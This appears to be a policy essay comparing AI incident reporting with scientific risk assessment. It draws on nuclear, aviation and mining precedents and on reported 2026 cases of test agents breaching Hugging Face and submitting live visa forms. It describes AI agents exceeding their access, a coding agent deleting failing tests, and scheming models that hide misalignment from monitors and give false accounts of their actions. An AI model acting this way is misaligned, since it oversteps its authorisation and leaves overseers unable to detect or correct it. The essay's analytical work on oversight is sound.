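# Should an International AI Body Track Incidents and Near Misses Instead of Publishing Assessments?

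## The choice between assessing AI risk and tracking AI incidents

An international body can warn governments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. It can ask experts to review published research and write periodic reports on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how certain those conclusions are. Or it can collect reports of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and issue an alert when an event matters to other countries. Climate policy relies on expert assessment through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), while aviation safety and disease control rely heavily on event reports.

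The United Nations set up an expert panel on AI in 2025, but there is no worldwide system for reporting AI incidents. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision) made by OpenAI and Anthropic reached other organisations' computers during the companies' own tests. These incidents made it a pressing question whether to create a reporting system, and whether it should replace assessments of AI risk or supplement them. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier developers ("developers" for short), the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

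### What the words mean

An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm. In the summer of 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model submitted the real form on the State Department's live site instead. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications this way, in May and August. It processed none of them and reported no compromise of its systems.

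A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to an incident, whether or not one has happened. In the visa case, the hazard was the test model's access to a live government website, and that access existed before the first form was submitted.

Incidents can be caused by misalignment or misuse. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues something its developer and users did not intend, as when a coding agent told to fix a program deletes the tests the program keeps failing. *Misuse* means that a person uses an AI system to do harm, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write phishing emails. The difference matters for reporting because they tend to leave evidence in different places. Misuse tends to leave victims and sometimes a police file. Misalignment that shows up in *internal use*, meaning a developer's own training, testing and use of its models, may leave traces only in the developer's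 logs.

People define these terms differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared definitions and found that policy bodies mostly count only harm that has happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, does this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, also counts "near harm". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) included near misses in its definition of "incident" and noted that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. The visa applications would therefore count as an incident under some definitions but probably wouldn't be recorded at all under others.

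### The two jobs, and who does them now

An assessment body works from what others have published. Its members gather studies, weigh them where they conflict, state their confidence and deliver a report on a schedule. This suits slow trends and dangers that have not yet occurred but that research gives reason to expect, though not events that only one company knows about.

An incident body works from reports of individual events. Someone close to an event files a report, and staff check it, compare it with others and decide whether to alert anyone. This can take days, whereas an assessment takes months. But an incident body depends on people choosing or being required to report, and it has little to offer on a danger that has not yet produced an incident or near miss.

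The most prominent assessment body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly established it in resolution 79/325, the *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the Panel. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, with no more than two from any one country or employer and none from the UN's staff. They must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and may add shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. They work from existing research and do not cover military AI. The resolution gives them neither the power to demand data from companies nor the task of collecting reports of incidents or near misses.

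The UN General Assembly adopted that resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The following February, it voted 117 to 2 to approve the Panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", though two of its members are American. Minkara (2026), of the UN's information centre in Washington, notes that the members' term runs until 11 February 2029.

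The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) has announced the first comprehensive report for 2027. The preliminary report acknowledges the Panel's predicament: governments need scientific evidence to act on, but conclusive evidence may arrive only after the chance to prevent harm has passed.

The International AI Safety Report does similar work outside the UN. Some thirty governments back the report, which grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN Panel. The OECD tracks AI incidents and hazards through a monitor it compiles from news coverage. Developers also submit documents to the OECD under its Hiroshima reporting framework, but these describe how a company manages risk in general rather than particular events.

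No worldwide body appears to take incident reports directly from AI developers, as of early December 2026. The European Union comes closest. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but the EU is a regional regulator that applies its own law. OpenAI also notified a UN agency in 2026, but only as the owner of an affected website. UN Trade and Development (UNCTAD) disclosed that the company had told it of a "rogue AI model" that targeted its statistics website more than 16,000 times between April and June, without disrupting the service or exposing confidential information (Arete News, *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N.*, 2026). UNCTAD responded by calling for mandatory reporting.

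The national reporting systems that an international body might draw on are underdeveloped. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, reviewed public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The United States began building a channel only in October. According to Hoefer, the White House's AI task force declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to do so. Countries that do receive reports also lack agreed rules for passing them on. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no operational criteria anywhere for moving an AI incident from national to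 international handling.

### Where the proposal came from

Researchers proposed incident reporting for AI well before the UN took an interest. Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues collected the early literature. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues suggested that developers share incidents, including events that could have caused harm but didn't, through a neutral third party that would remove identifying details. They argued that companies left to themselves will share too little, because the company that shares bears all the embarrassment while the others benefit from the lesson. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts whether leading AI labs should report accidents and near misses to state actors and other labs; 76% strongly agreed and another 20% somewhat agreed. The same year, Shrishak proposed a voluntary, confidential near-miss system modeled on aviation's, with limited immunity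 from fines for those who report.

None of these proposals centred on a world body. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023), the interim report of the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, includes both jobs among its seven functions for global AI governance. The body, a group of experts, was formed in October 2023 and published the report two months later. Function 1 is regular expert assessment in the manner of the IPCC, perhaps every six months. Function 6 is "Monitor risks, report incidents, coordinate emergency response", which the group modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's practices on nuclear safety and the World Health Organization's disease surveillance.

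The group also estimated that scientific assessment would take 6 to 12 months to set up, while the information-sharing and emergency-response work under function 6 would take more than 36 months. By that estimate, nobody should have expected a global incident function before the end of 2026.

The proposed global capacity to monitor and respond to incidents was then reduced to a voluntary agenda item and, in under two years, dropped from the text. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, made a scientific panel its first recommendation. It gave incidents one line under its second, a twice-yearly policy dialogue where governments and others would voluntarily share incidents that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond". In 2025 the General Assembly created the Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which meets once a year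 for up to two days. The resolution has the Dialogue share "best practices and lessons learned" but does not mention incidents.

GovAI points out that although several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, the public learned of the 2026 agent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies' own disclosures and the companies that the agents had breached. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report.

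### Three versions of the question

The question of whether an international body should track incidents instead of publishing assessments can mean three things, and the arguments for one do not apply to the others.

Taken literally, tracking incidents instead of publishing assessments means *replacement*, with the body winding down its assessments and spending the money and attention on incidents. No prominent figure appears to argue for this. The United States opposes the Panel, but Lovelace objected to the UN governing AI at all and did not propose incident tracking as an alternative. Those who want incident reporting nearly always want it in addition to other work. The World Internet Conference, for instance, lists coordinated incident reporting alongside coordinated safety evaluation of models. Replacement still matters as a limiting case, because a body with a fixed budget that takes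 on incident tracking will do less assessment.

Another possibility is *addition*, in which a body that already writes assessments also takes in incident reports. The UN's advisory group allowed for this in 2023, when it wrote that its functions could fall to individual institutions or to a network of them. The Panel has since moved slightly toward covering events. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced the Panel's first thematic brief, which came out on 21 September and analysed the Hugging Face breach, an event that was already public. One Panel member, Qinghua Lu, pointed to incident reporting in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity as a practice to adapt, but did not propose that the Panel run such a system. Explicit advocates of addition are hard to find. One argument for it is that people who know the research are well placed to see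 what an odd event means. However, a company's lawyers may be reluctant to send a confidential account to a group whose job is to publish. The General Assembly would also have to change the Panel's mandate, and it may take up the Panel's terms of reference in the session that opens in September 2027.

Most political effort has gone into a second body, or at least a separate channel. On 21 September 2026, 22 leaders and ministers signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked governments and regional organisations to share reports of serious safety incidents and, in a separate paragraph, asked UN members to explore a new international institution. The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities pass agreed thresholds, but the signatories did not say that it should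 receive the incident reports. No American or Chinese leader signed, which is awkward because most frontier developers are in those two countries.

One of the signatories, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong of Singapore, proposed a smaller step on 28 October, a voluntary pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), interested countries would first agree on categories of incident and on what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports, and only later decide whether a broader arrangement is workable. Wong wants governments, businesses and others who use AI to report incidents and near misses, because users run into failures that developers' reporting may not capture. Finland and Norway promised expert talks on AI safety, but they set no timetable and did not say that the pilot would go ahead.

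*Incident reporting* proposes a bilateral system in which developers in the United States and China would report voluntarily and confidentially, without penalty, and a joint working group would review the reports. National institutions would coordinate at first, to lay the groundwork for an international AI safety body.

Other recent statements do not set out a design and are compatible with either adding to an existing body's work or creating a second body. Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to share warnings about serious incidents. Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

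Anyone designing an international AI body first needs to decide how to judge early warning, because supporters of assessments and supporters of incident tracking both claim to provide it but rarely mean the same thing. The designer can then compare the track records of scientific assessment, aviation's accident and near-miss reporting, disease surveillance, and the AI incident databases that use public sources, and test both approaches against the agent incidents of 2026. If incident reporting still looks worth having, the next decisions are which events developers must report and then what would induce them to report honestly. The designer should decide last who receives, investigates and publishes the reports, because an office that expects a dozen grave cases a year needs different staff and legal powers from one that expects thousands of near misses.

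## Measuring which approach warns earlier

Assessments and incident reports can each be early in one sense and late in another, so a fair comparison needs to measure how long before the harm each approach gives a warning, what share of dangers it catches, how often it raises a false alarm, and whether anyone can act on its warnings.

*Lead time* is the time between a warning and the harm it warns of. It should be measured from when the warning reaches someone who could act on it, which may be long after an engineer first noticed the problem. The warning also has to be specific enough that it could turn out wrong. A statement that AI may one day cause a catastrophe has a very long lead time, but no government could plan around it.

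The share of dangers caught is the fraction of serious harms that a system warned of beforehand. Nobody can yet calculate it for the gravest AI harms, which have not happened, so a designer has to reason about which kinds of danger each system could detect. False alarms are warnings of dangers that were not there. They are hard to count because, as with a false alarm, no harm follows when a warning leads someone to remove a real danger.

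Catching more dangers usually means accepting more false alarms. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), an expert committee's report on warning signs in hazardous industries, describes this trade-off for incident systems. With a high reporting threshold, dangerous events go unreported, especially kinds that nobody anticipated, while with a low one, trivial events can overwhelm the staff until people stop taking the system seriously. Experts writing an assessment face a similar choice when they decide how much evidence they need before mentioning a risk.

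A warning can do well on the first three measures and still fail on the fourth. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The staff misread the signals for a time but halted the sequence before it did damage. According to the National Academy of Engineering, plant management documented the event and learned from it, but told nobody outside the plant. A year and a half later, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, similar signals confused the operators, and part of the reactor core melted.

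### What near misses add

Serious accidents are rare in a well-run industry, so counting them is a poor way to tell whether the danger is growing. Near misses are more common, and the National Academy of Engineering committee gives other reasons to study them. The equipment is usually intact after a near miss and people are more willing to talk, whereas an accident can destroy evidence of its cause and fear of liability can keep witnesses quiet. A near miss can also reveal a kind of failure that no one had thought to include in a risk model.

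A near miss, though, is evidence both of danger, because something went wrong, and of safety, because nothing terrible followed. Foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank and struck the orbiter on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had photographs, and engineers and managers came to regard the strikes as normal. In 2003 foam pierced the left wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its way back to Earth. The committee knew of no comprehensive study of whether near-miss programmes are worth their cost, although it firmly believed that they often are.

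### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how much earlier near misses can give a warning. Suppose one kind of near miss happens 12 times a year among a country's developers, and each has a 1-in-300 chance of becoming serious harm. Serious harm then happens about once every 25 years (12 ÷ 300 = 0.04 a year). If the near-miss rate triples to 36 a year, perhaps because developers have given their agents more access, serious harm will happen about once every eight years.

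After the change, a body that counted only serious harm would wait more than eight years, on average, for its first case. It would learn little from that case, because even at the old rate there was a 28% chance of at least one in a period that long.

A body that counts near misses can do much better. If near misses occur independently and at a steady average rate, the number in any period follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly k events is e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!, where λ is the average. At the old rate, a quarter brings 3 near misses on average, and the chance of 9 or more is about 0.4%. After the rate triples, the average is 9, so there is a 54% chance that the first quarter brings at least 9 and a 79% chance that at least one of the first two quarters does. Three months of reports can therefore be enough to reveal the change, if developers report every near miss.

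Now suppose that developers report only one near miss in five.

| Share reported | Period | Average reports, old rate | Average reports, tripled rate | Chance of so many at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Quarter | 3 | 9 | 0.4% (9 or more) |
| One in five | Quarter | 0.6 | 1.8 | 12% (2 or more) |
| One in five | Year | 2.4 | 7.2 | 1.2% (7 or more) |

A single quarter is no longer enough, because the body would receive two reports in about one quarter in eight even if nothing had changed. It needs about a year of reports, so its warning comes no sooner than a yearly assessment. The assessment, however, might not mention the change if developers have published nothing about it.

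An international body could recover some of the lost time by pooling reports from several countries. If five countries each have 12 such near misses a year and developers in each report one in five, the body would receive 12 reports a year, as many as complete reporting would produce in one country. But this works only if the danger is growing in all five, because pooling would dilute a change in just one of them.

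A body will also raise more false alarms if it tracks more kinds of report. If it raises the alarm whenever it receives 9 reports of one kind in a quarter, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once in 66 years. If it tracks 100 kinds, it will have about three false alarms every two years. The true figure would probably be higher, because AI near misses are not independent. All 20 of the unfinished visa applications that Anthropic's model sent to the State Department came from the same hazard, and a body that logged them as 20 separate events would have recorded a surge.

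### When reporting changes but the danger does not

The average number of reports is the true number of events multiplied by the reporting rate, and the body sees only the reports. Suppose the number of near misses stays at 12 a year, but a scandal or a new law leads developers to report 60% of them instead of 20%. Reports rise from 2.4 to 7.2 a year, just as they would if near misses tripled and the reporting rate stayed the same. If near misses triple while the reporting rate falls from 20% to just under 7%, reports stay at 2.4 a year and the body doesn't notice the increase.

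More counting cannot separate the two explanations, so the body needs independent evidence of the reporting rate, such as audits or a second source that picks up the same events. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes a correction of this kind. A research team took the first 1,000 anonymous reports in an Australian database of problems during anaesthesia, 80 of which described a disconnected breathing circuit. Assuming that anaesthetists had reported 10% of such cases, the team estimated that the circuit disconnected in about 7 of every 10,000 operations. If the true reporting rate was 20%, disconnections happened half as often.

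Reporting can be far more complete than that. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the US aviation regulator's systems capture 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft. Most of those reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, and analysts can use the overlap between them to check for gaps.

### Weighing events instead of counting them

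Since 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has estimated how close each near miss came to disaster. This method is called *precursor analysis*. A precursor is an event that could be part of a chain leading to severe damage to a reactor's core.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps. Plants must report certain failures and emergencies by law, and a contractor reviews 100 to 200 of these reports a year. The contractor checks each one against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power, and discards about 85%. For the rest, an NRC analyst may need to use a computer model of the plant, which contains the ways its safeguards can fail and the probability of each failure. The analyst marks whatever failed in the real event as failed in the model and leaves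 the other safeguards with their usual chances of failing. After allowing for repairs the crew could have made, the analyst calculates the *conditional probability* of core damage, meaning its probability given what had already gone wrong.

Suppose a nuclear plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators does not start. If the other generator has a 1-in-50 chance of failing, and the crew has a 1-in-20 chance of not restoring power in time, the conditional probability of core damage is 1 in 1,000, provided the two failures are independent. If equipment was not working but no emergency occurred, the analyst calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted.

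The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally counts an event as a precursor if it scores 1 in a million or more, and as a "significant" precursor if it scores 1 in 1,000 or more. It includes significant precursors in its reports to Congress. The highest score on its list, 4 in 10, is for a 1975 fire that an engineer started at the Browns Ferry plant while using a candle to look for air leaks.

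These weights make a large difference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count would weight all 74 equally.

The number of events and the danger they pose can even move in different directions. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 implied severe core damage about once in every 435 years of a reactor's operation. Using the same method, analysts found 58 precursors in 1980 and 1981, no fewer per year than before, but the estimated frequency of core damage fell to about once in 6,250 reactor-years because the events were less dangerous. The NRC later changed its models and selection rules so often that Sattison advises against reading long-term trends from the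 reports.

An AI incident body could adopt the NRC's idea, but it could not yet do the same calculations. The NRC has detailed models of the plants it regulates and decades of data on how often their parts fail. It also has inspectors permanently stationed at each plant, and Sattison describes compliance with the reporting rules as "virtually absolute". There is no comparable model of how an AI agent's intrusion into another company's network might grow into a catastrophe. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that it may be impossible even to define precursors precisely for a new technology. Analysts could still record which safeguards failed, which held and how many more failures would have led to serious harm, and use those records to rank AI events roughly.

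The choice of precursor can distort the result. In 1990, Paté-Cornell and a colleague estimated a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight that failed heat-shield tiles would cause the loss of a space shuttle. Their study took account of tiles that technicians had found to be poorly glued. NASA thought this estimate was too high and had a contractor redo the analysis using tiles lost in flight. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, so the estimate dropped to 1 in 3,000. After two more tiles came off, it returned to about 1 in 1,000. The poorly glued tiles were hazards rather than near misses, but there were enough of them to learn from.

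A score also can't replace a description of what happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 a probability of 1 in 1,000, which barely qualifies as significant. That number would probably not have alarmed anyone at Three Mile Island. The operators there needed to know how the Davis-Besse operators had misread the signals.

### Whether small failures predict large ones

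The worked example was based on the assumption that a fixed share of near misses becomes serious harm, so more near misses mean more harm. This assumption has a long history in workplace safety. Starting in 1931, the American safety pioneer Herbert Heinrich argued that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. Safety trainers still draw the ratio as a triangle, with the major injury at the top.

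*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* uses similar figures to argue that AI near misses may be worth reporting. It cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Neither source is strong evidence for AI. The 300 figure matches Heinrich's and may not be independent of it. The hospital percentages describe what staff reported, which may differ from what happened.

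Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio against the original data. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, reports that attempts to find the research failed, and that even the people who prepared the book's fifth edition had only the earlier editions to work from. Manuele's main objection, which would stand even if the ratio were right, is that small and severe accidents often have different causes, so reducing the number of accidents may not reduce severe ones equally. Marriott's *Triangular Fallacy* goes further, arguing that there are few, if any, causal links between minor and major accidents, and that work on minor ones draws attention away from the greatest risks.

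Manuele describes a fatal accident at a plant that produced a toxic gas without colour or smell. The plant's gas alarms were wearing out, and an auditor recommended replacing them, but the managers refused and cut the maintenance staff by a third. Supervisors let employees enter the area without testing for gas. Eventually the alarms failed, and a worker who went in died. The audit had given warning of the danger, which a tally of cuts and sprains would not have done. An audit has more in common with an assessment than with an incident report.

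Evidence from American mines supports a narrower version of Heinrich's idea. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there the next. Each additional reportable event without an injury was associated with 8% higher odds of a death the following year. This fell to 2% after adjustment for hours worked and other kinds of accident. Injuries that caused lost workdays were the most common kind of event, but after the same adjustment they had no detectable link with later deaths.

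A likely explanation is that mines must report events such as roof falls, floods, fires and gas explosions even when nobody gets hurt, and all of these can kill miners. A strained back has less in common with a mine disaster. The link may not be causal, since a badly run mine may have more of every kind of incident. Other research is divided. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found that minor and severe accidents have different causes and another that found the same causes for both.

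An AI incident body therefore has good reason to collect near misses that resemble the catastrophes it fears, and much less reason to collect every small failure in the hope that a large number of reports will be informative. An agent that gets through a security barrier and stops is worth reporting even if it does no damage, while a chatbot's wrong answer about a train timetable probably isn't.

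### Models that hide misalignment

Many AI dangers probably cause smaller failures before they cause serious harm. People who misuse AI vary in skill, so clumsy fraudsters and hackers are likely to fail or do limited damage before capable ones do a great deal. Clumsy misalignment should also show up first in small failures. If faulty training has taught an agent to cheat at its tasks, the agent will probably cheat often, including when little is at stake and someone is checking.

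Researchers call a model *scheming* if it behaves well while it is weak or under observation, then pursues its own aims once it expects to succeed. Unlike a valve or a mine roof, such a model has a reason to avoid near misses, because each one could lead its developer to retrain or restrict it. Terrorism is a closer parallel, and Paté-Cornell compares the search for its warning signs to looking for a needle in a haystack "hidden by an opponent intent on deception".

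Near-miss counts could mislead people about this danger. A fall from 12 reports a year to 4 would normally be good news, but it could also mean that a model had become better at hiding. Developers might cause this by accident if they train away every failure they notice, because only the failures they miss would remain.

The main reply is that hiding is difficult. A model has to judge when it can succeed, and it may judge wrongly. Developers run many copies of each model and keep building new ones, so a less capable model may try first and fail. A model must also act to conceal an attempt, such as by giving a false account of what it did, and that can fail too. If a developer has a 5% chance of noticing any one attempt, it has a 92% chance of noticing at least one out of 50.

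That calculation depends on the attempts being independent, which they may not be, because a method that gets past a monitor once may get past it every time. It also depends on the model needing many attempts. If one attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe, the developer's chance of noticing is only 5%.

Because failed concealment would be rare, even a single report could matter a lot. Suppose experts think there is a 1% chance that a certain model is hiding its aims. If it is, it has a 10% chance of slipping up visibly within a year. If it isn't, there is a 0.1% chance that an ordinary bug will look like such a slip. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, one such report raises the experts' estimate from 1% to about 50%. A year without a report lowers it only to about 0.9%.

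On these numbers, an incident body could give a valuable warning about a scheming model, but the absence of a warning would give governments almost no reassurance. For that they would need other evidence, such as experiments that give a model the opportunity to misbehave when nobody appears to be watching, and reviewing such research is a job for an assessment body.

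## Producing a warning by scientific assessment

An assessment body decides what its report will cover, sets a cut-off date for evidence, drafts the text, sends it to outside reviewers, asks governments to comment on or approve it, and publishes. Most of these steps make the warning more credible but also later or vaguer. The IPCC, which gives governments the largest role, takes five to seven years to produce a full set of reports. The UN's AI panel, which does not need governments to approve its text, published its first report less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its members.

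### From scope to publication

The IPCC's member governments set the scope of its reports, which gives them a reason to care about the answers but takes time. The session that agreed the outlines of the next three main reports ended more than 30 hours late, according to IISD's *IPCC agrees Working Group report outlines, no decision on delivery timeline*. A narrower scope leaves less to argue about. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) left out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered, and concentrated on new risks from the most capable models. The report may lose some of its audience as a result. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point out that many governments worry more about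 missing AI's economic benefits.

The IPCC does no research of its own, and it counts a paper only if a journal has accepted it by the cut-off date. The IPCC says the cut-off keeps a report reasonably current while leaving authors time to evaluate everything in it. AI researchers often publish important work outside journals, so the International AI Safety Report also accepts papers that haven't been peer reviewed, and its authors have to judge their quality themselves. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025.

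During drafting, authors decide how confident they can be on each point. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists subjects on which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effect on jobs and how far it could help people make biological weapons. Such a list shows a government where its policy rests on guesswork. The Panel met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said the members wrote the report in about a month and a half.

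Outside review catches mistakes and lets critics object before publication. Specialists read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report. A full draft then goes to nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to companies and civil society groups. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition. Their staff may know from internal work that a claim is out of date, but the report cannot cite work the companies have not published. The UN Panel saved time at this stage by describing its preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts later.

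The bodies differ most in how much say they give governments. Representatives of 195 countries approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has accepted every sentence cannot easily dismiss the summary afterwards, and Pouget and colleagues credit this process with getting IPCC findings directly into national policy. But the process is slow and lets political interests influence the wording. Governments' nominees can comment on the International AI Safety Report but cannot veto its contents. The UN Panel has full discretion over its text. According to the United Nations transcript of the launch, Bengio said that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart.

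Publication usually comes just before a political meeting, when governments are paying attention. The UN Panel released its report five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The International AI Safety Report came out in the same month as India's AI summit.

### How long it takes

The IPCC's current cycle began in July 2023 and will end with a synthesis report in the second half of 2029, according to EnviroNews Nigeria. Even its shorter reports take years. The IPCC had agreed the outline of a special report on cities by August 2024 and scheduled publication for March 2027.

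| Report | Starting point | Published or planned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, three main reports | Cycle began July 2023 | May to July 2028 (proposed) | About 5 years |
| IPCC, synthesis report | Cycle began July 2023 | Second half of 2029 | 6 years or more |
| IPCC, special report on cities | Outline agreed August 2024 | March 2027 | 2 years 7 months |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | Commissioned November 2023 | January 2025 | 14 months |
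| International AI Safety Report, second edition | Planning began February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| UN AI Panel, preliminary report | Members appointed February 2026 | July 2026 | Under 5 months |

The UN Panel's time is not fully comparable with the others because its first comprehensive report is not due until 2027. The 2028 dates for the IPCC were only a proposal. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the dispute counted five sessions in a row at which governments failed to agree on when the main reports should appear. Some wanted them in 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. Others wanted longer, partly because countries with few staff would struggle to review three reports back to back, as Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history* explains. IPCC's *Progress with timeline of AR7* records a proposal to move the approvals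 to late 2028 and early 2029. Because the IPCC works by consensus, a few governments can hold up the timetable.

An AI assessment on that schedule would be badly out of date. The UN Panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If the next International AI Safety Report appears in February 2027, readers will by then be relying on evidence 14 months old. At those rates, AI systems would by then be able to complete tasks 4 to 11 times as long. Over five years, even the slower rate would increase task length more than 300-fold.

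The International AI Safety Report now fills some of the gap with shorter "Key Updates". The foreword to the first update, DSIT's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), says that AI is moving too quickly for a single yearly publication. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025), the second came out on 25 November 2025. That was about ten weeks before the next full edition. The UN Panel's thematic briefs serve the same purpose. Its September brief on the Hugging Face breach shows that an assessment body can respond within months to an event that is already public.

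### Warning before anything has happened

In 2025, several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. An incident body would have had nothing to report until somebody attempted such an attack, but Bengio and colleagues could report the danger without one. They could also qualify the test results by noting that nobody knows how far the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work would still stop an attacker.

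*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) draws the contrast more sharply, arguing that incident reporting limits further harm, exposes weak controls and guides corrections, but does not prevent hazards in advance. That last claim is a little too strong, because a near miss can lead a developer to remove a hazard before anyone is hurt.

Assessments can also explain why something goes wrong, which makes it easier to predict where it will happen next. Bengio and colleagues describe how training goals capture only part of what developers want. For instance, a model may learn to predict the next word when its developer wants accurate and helpful answers. They also report that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests. These findings suggest that good test results may be less informative about future models than they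 were about earlier ones. A single incident report might describe a model that passed its tests and then misbehaved, but it would not show whether other models had the same weakness.

Some risks never appear as events. If an employer never advertises a job, for example, no one would file an incident report. The UN Panel compares a US study, in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI, with Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

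### Old evidence, cautious wording and private data

The cut-off date understates how old the evidence in an assessment is. At the Panel's launch, Bengio said that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, during which the technology keeps improving. A paper published the day before the cut-off may therefore describe models that most people have stopped using.

Consensus can also soften a warning. Pouget and colleagues mention that critics have accused the IPCC of predicting climate impacts too optimistically for the sake of political compromise, but they do not test the charge. Testing it would require comparing the IPCC's past projections with what later happened, separately for temperature, sea level and other effects, since a panel can be too optimistic about one and right about another.

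The UN Panel removed governments from the drafting, but its members still had to agree among themselves. Ressa said that when 40 scientists must reach agreement, "you don't drift toward the most alarming claim", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". A government that read the report as the Panel's best estimate would therefore underestimate how worried some members are. Authors also face pressure over tone, as when Ireland's representative complained that the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report was "excessively negative".

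A report limited to what everyone accepts is useful for persuading doubters, but less useful for preparing for an unlikely catastrophe. The Panel could serve both purposes by publishing its disagreements alongside its shared findings, as its mandate permits. It already allows some dissent, since members need not endorse every point in the preliminary report.

The hardest failure to correct is that assessment bodies cannot see what developers are doing internally. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones they release. Outsiders cannot build their own for comparison, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. The UN Panel says that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. If an unreleased model begins to evade its developer's controls, an assessment body may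 not learn of it until the developer decides to publish.

### The evidence dilemma

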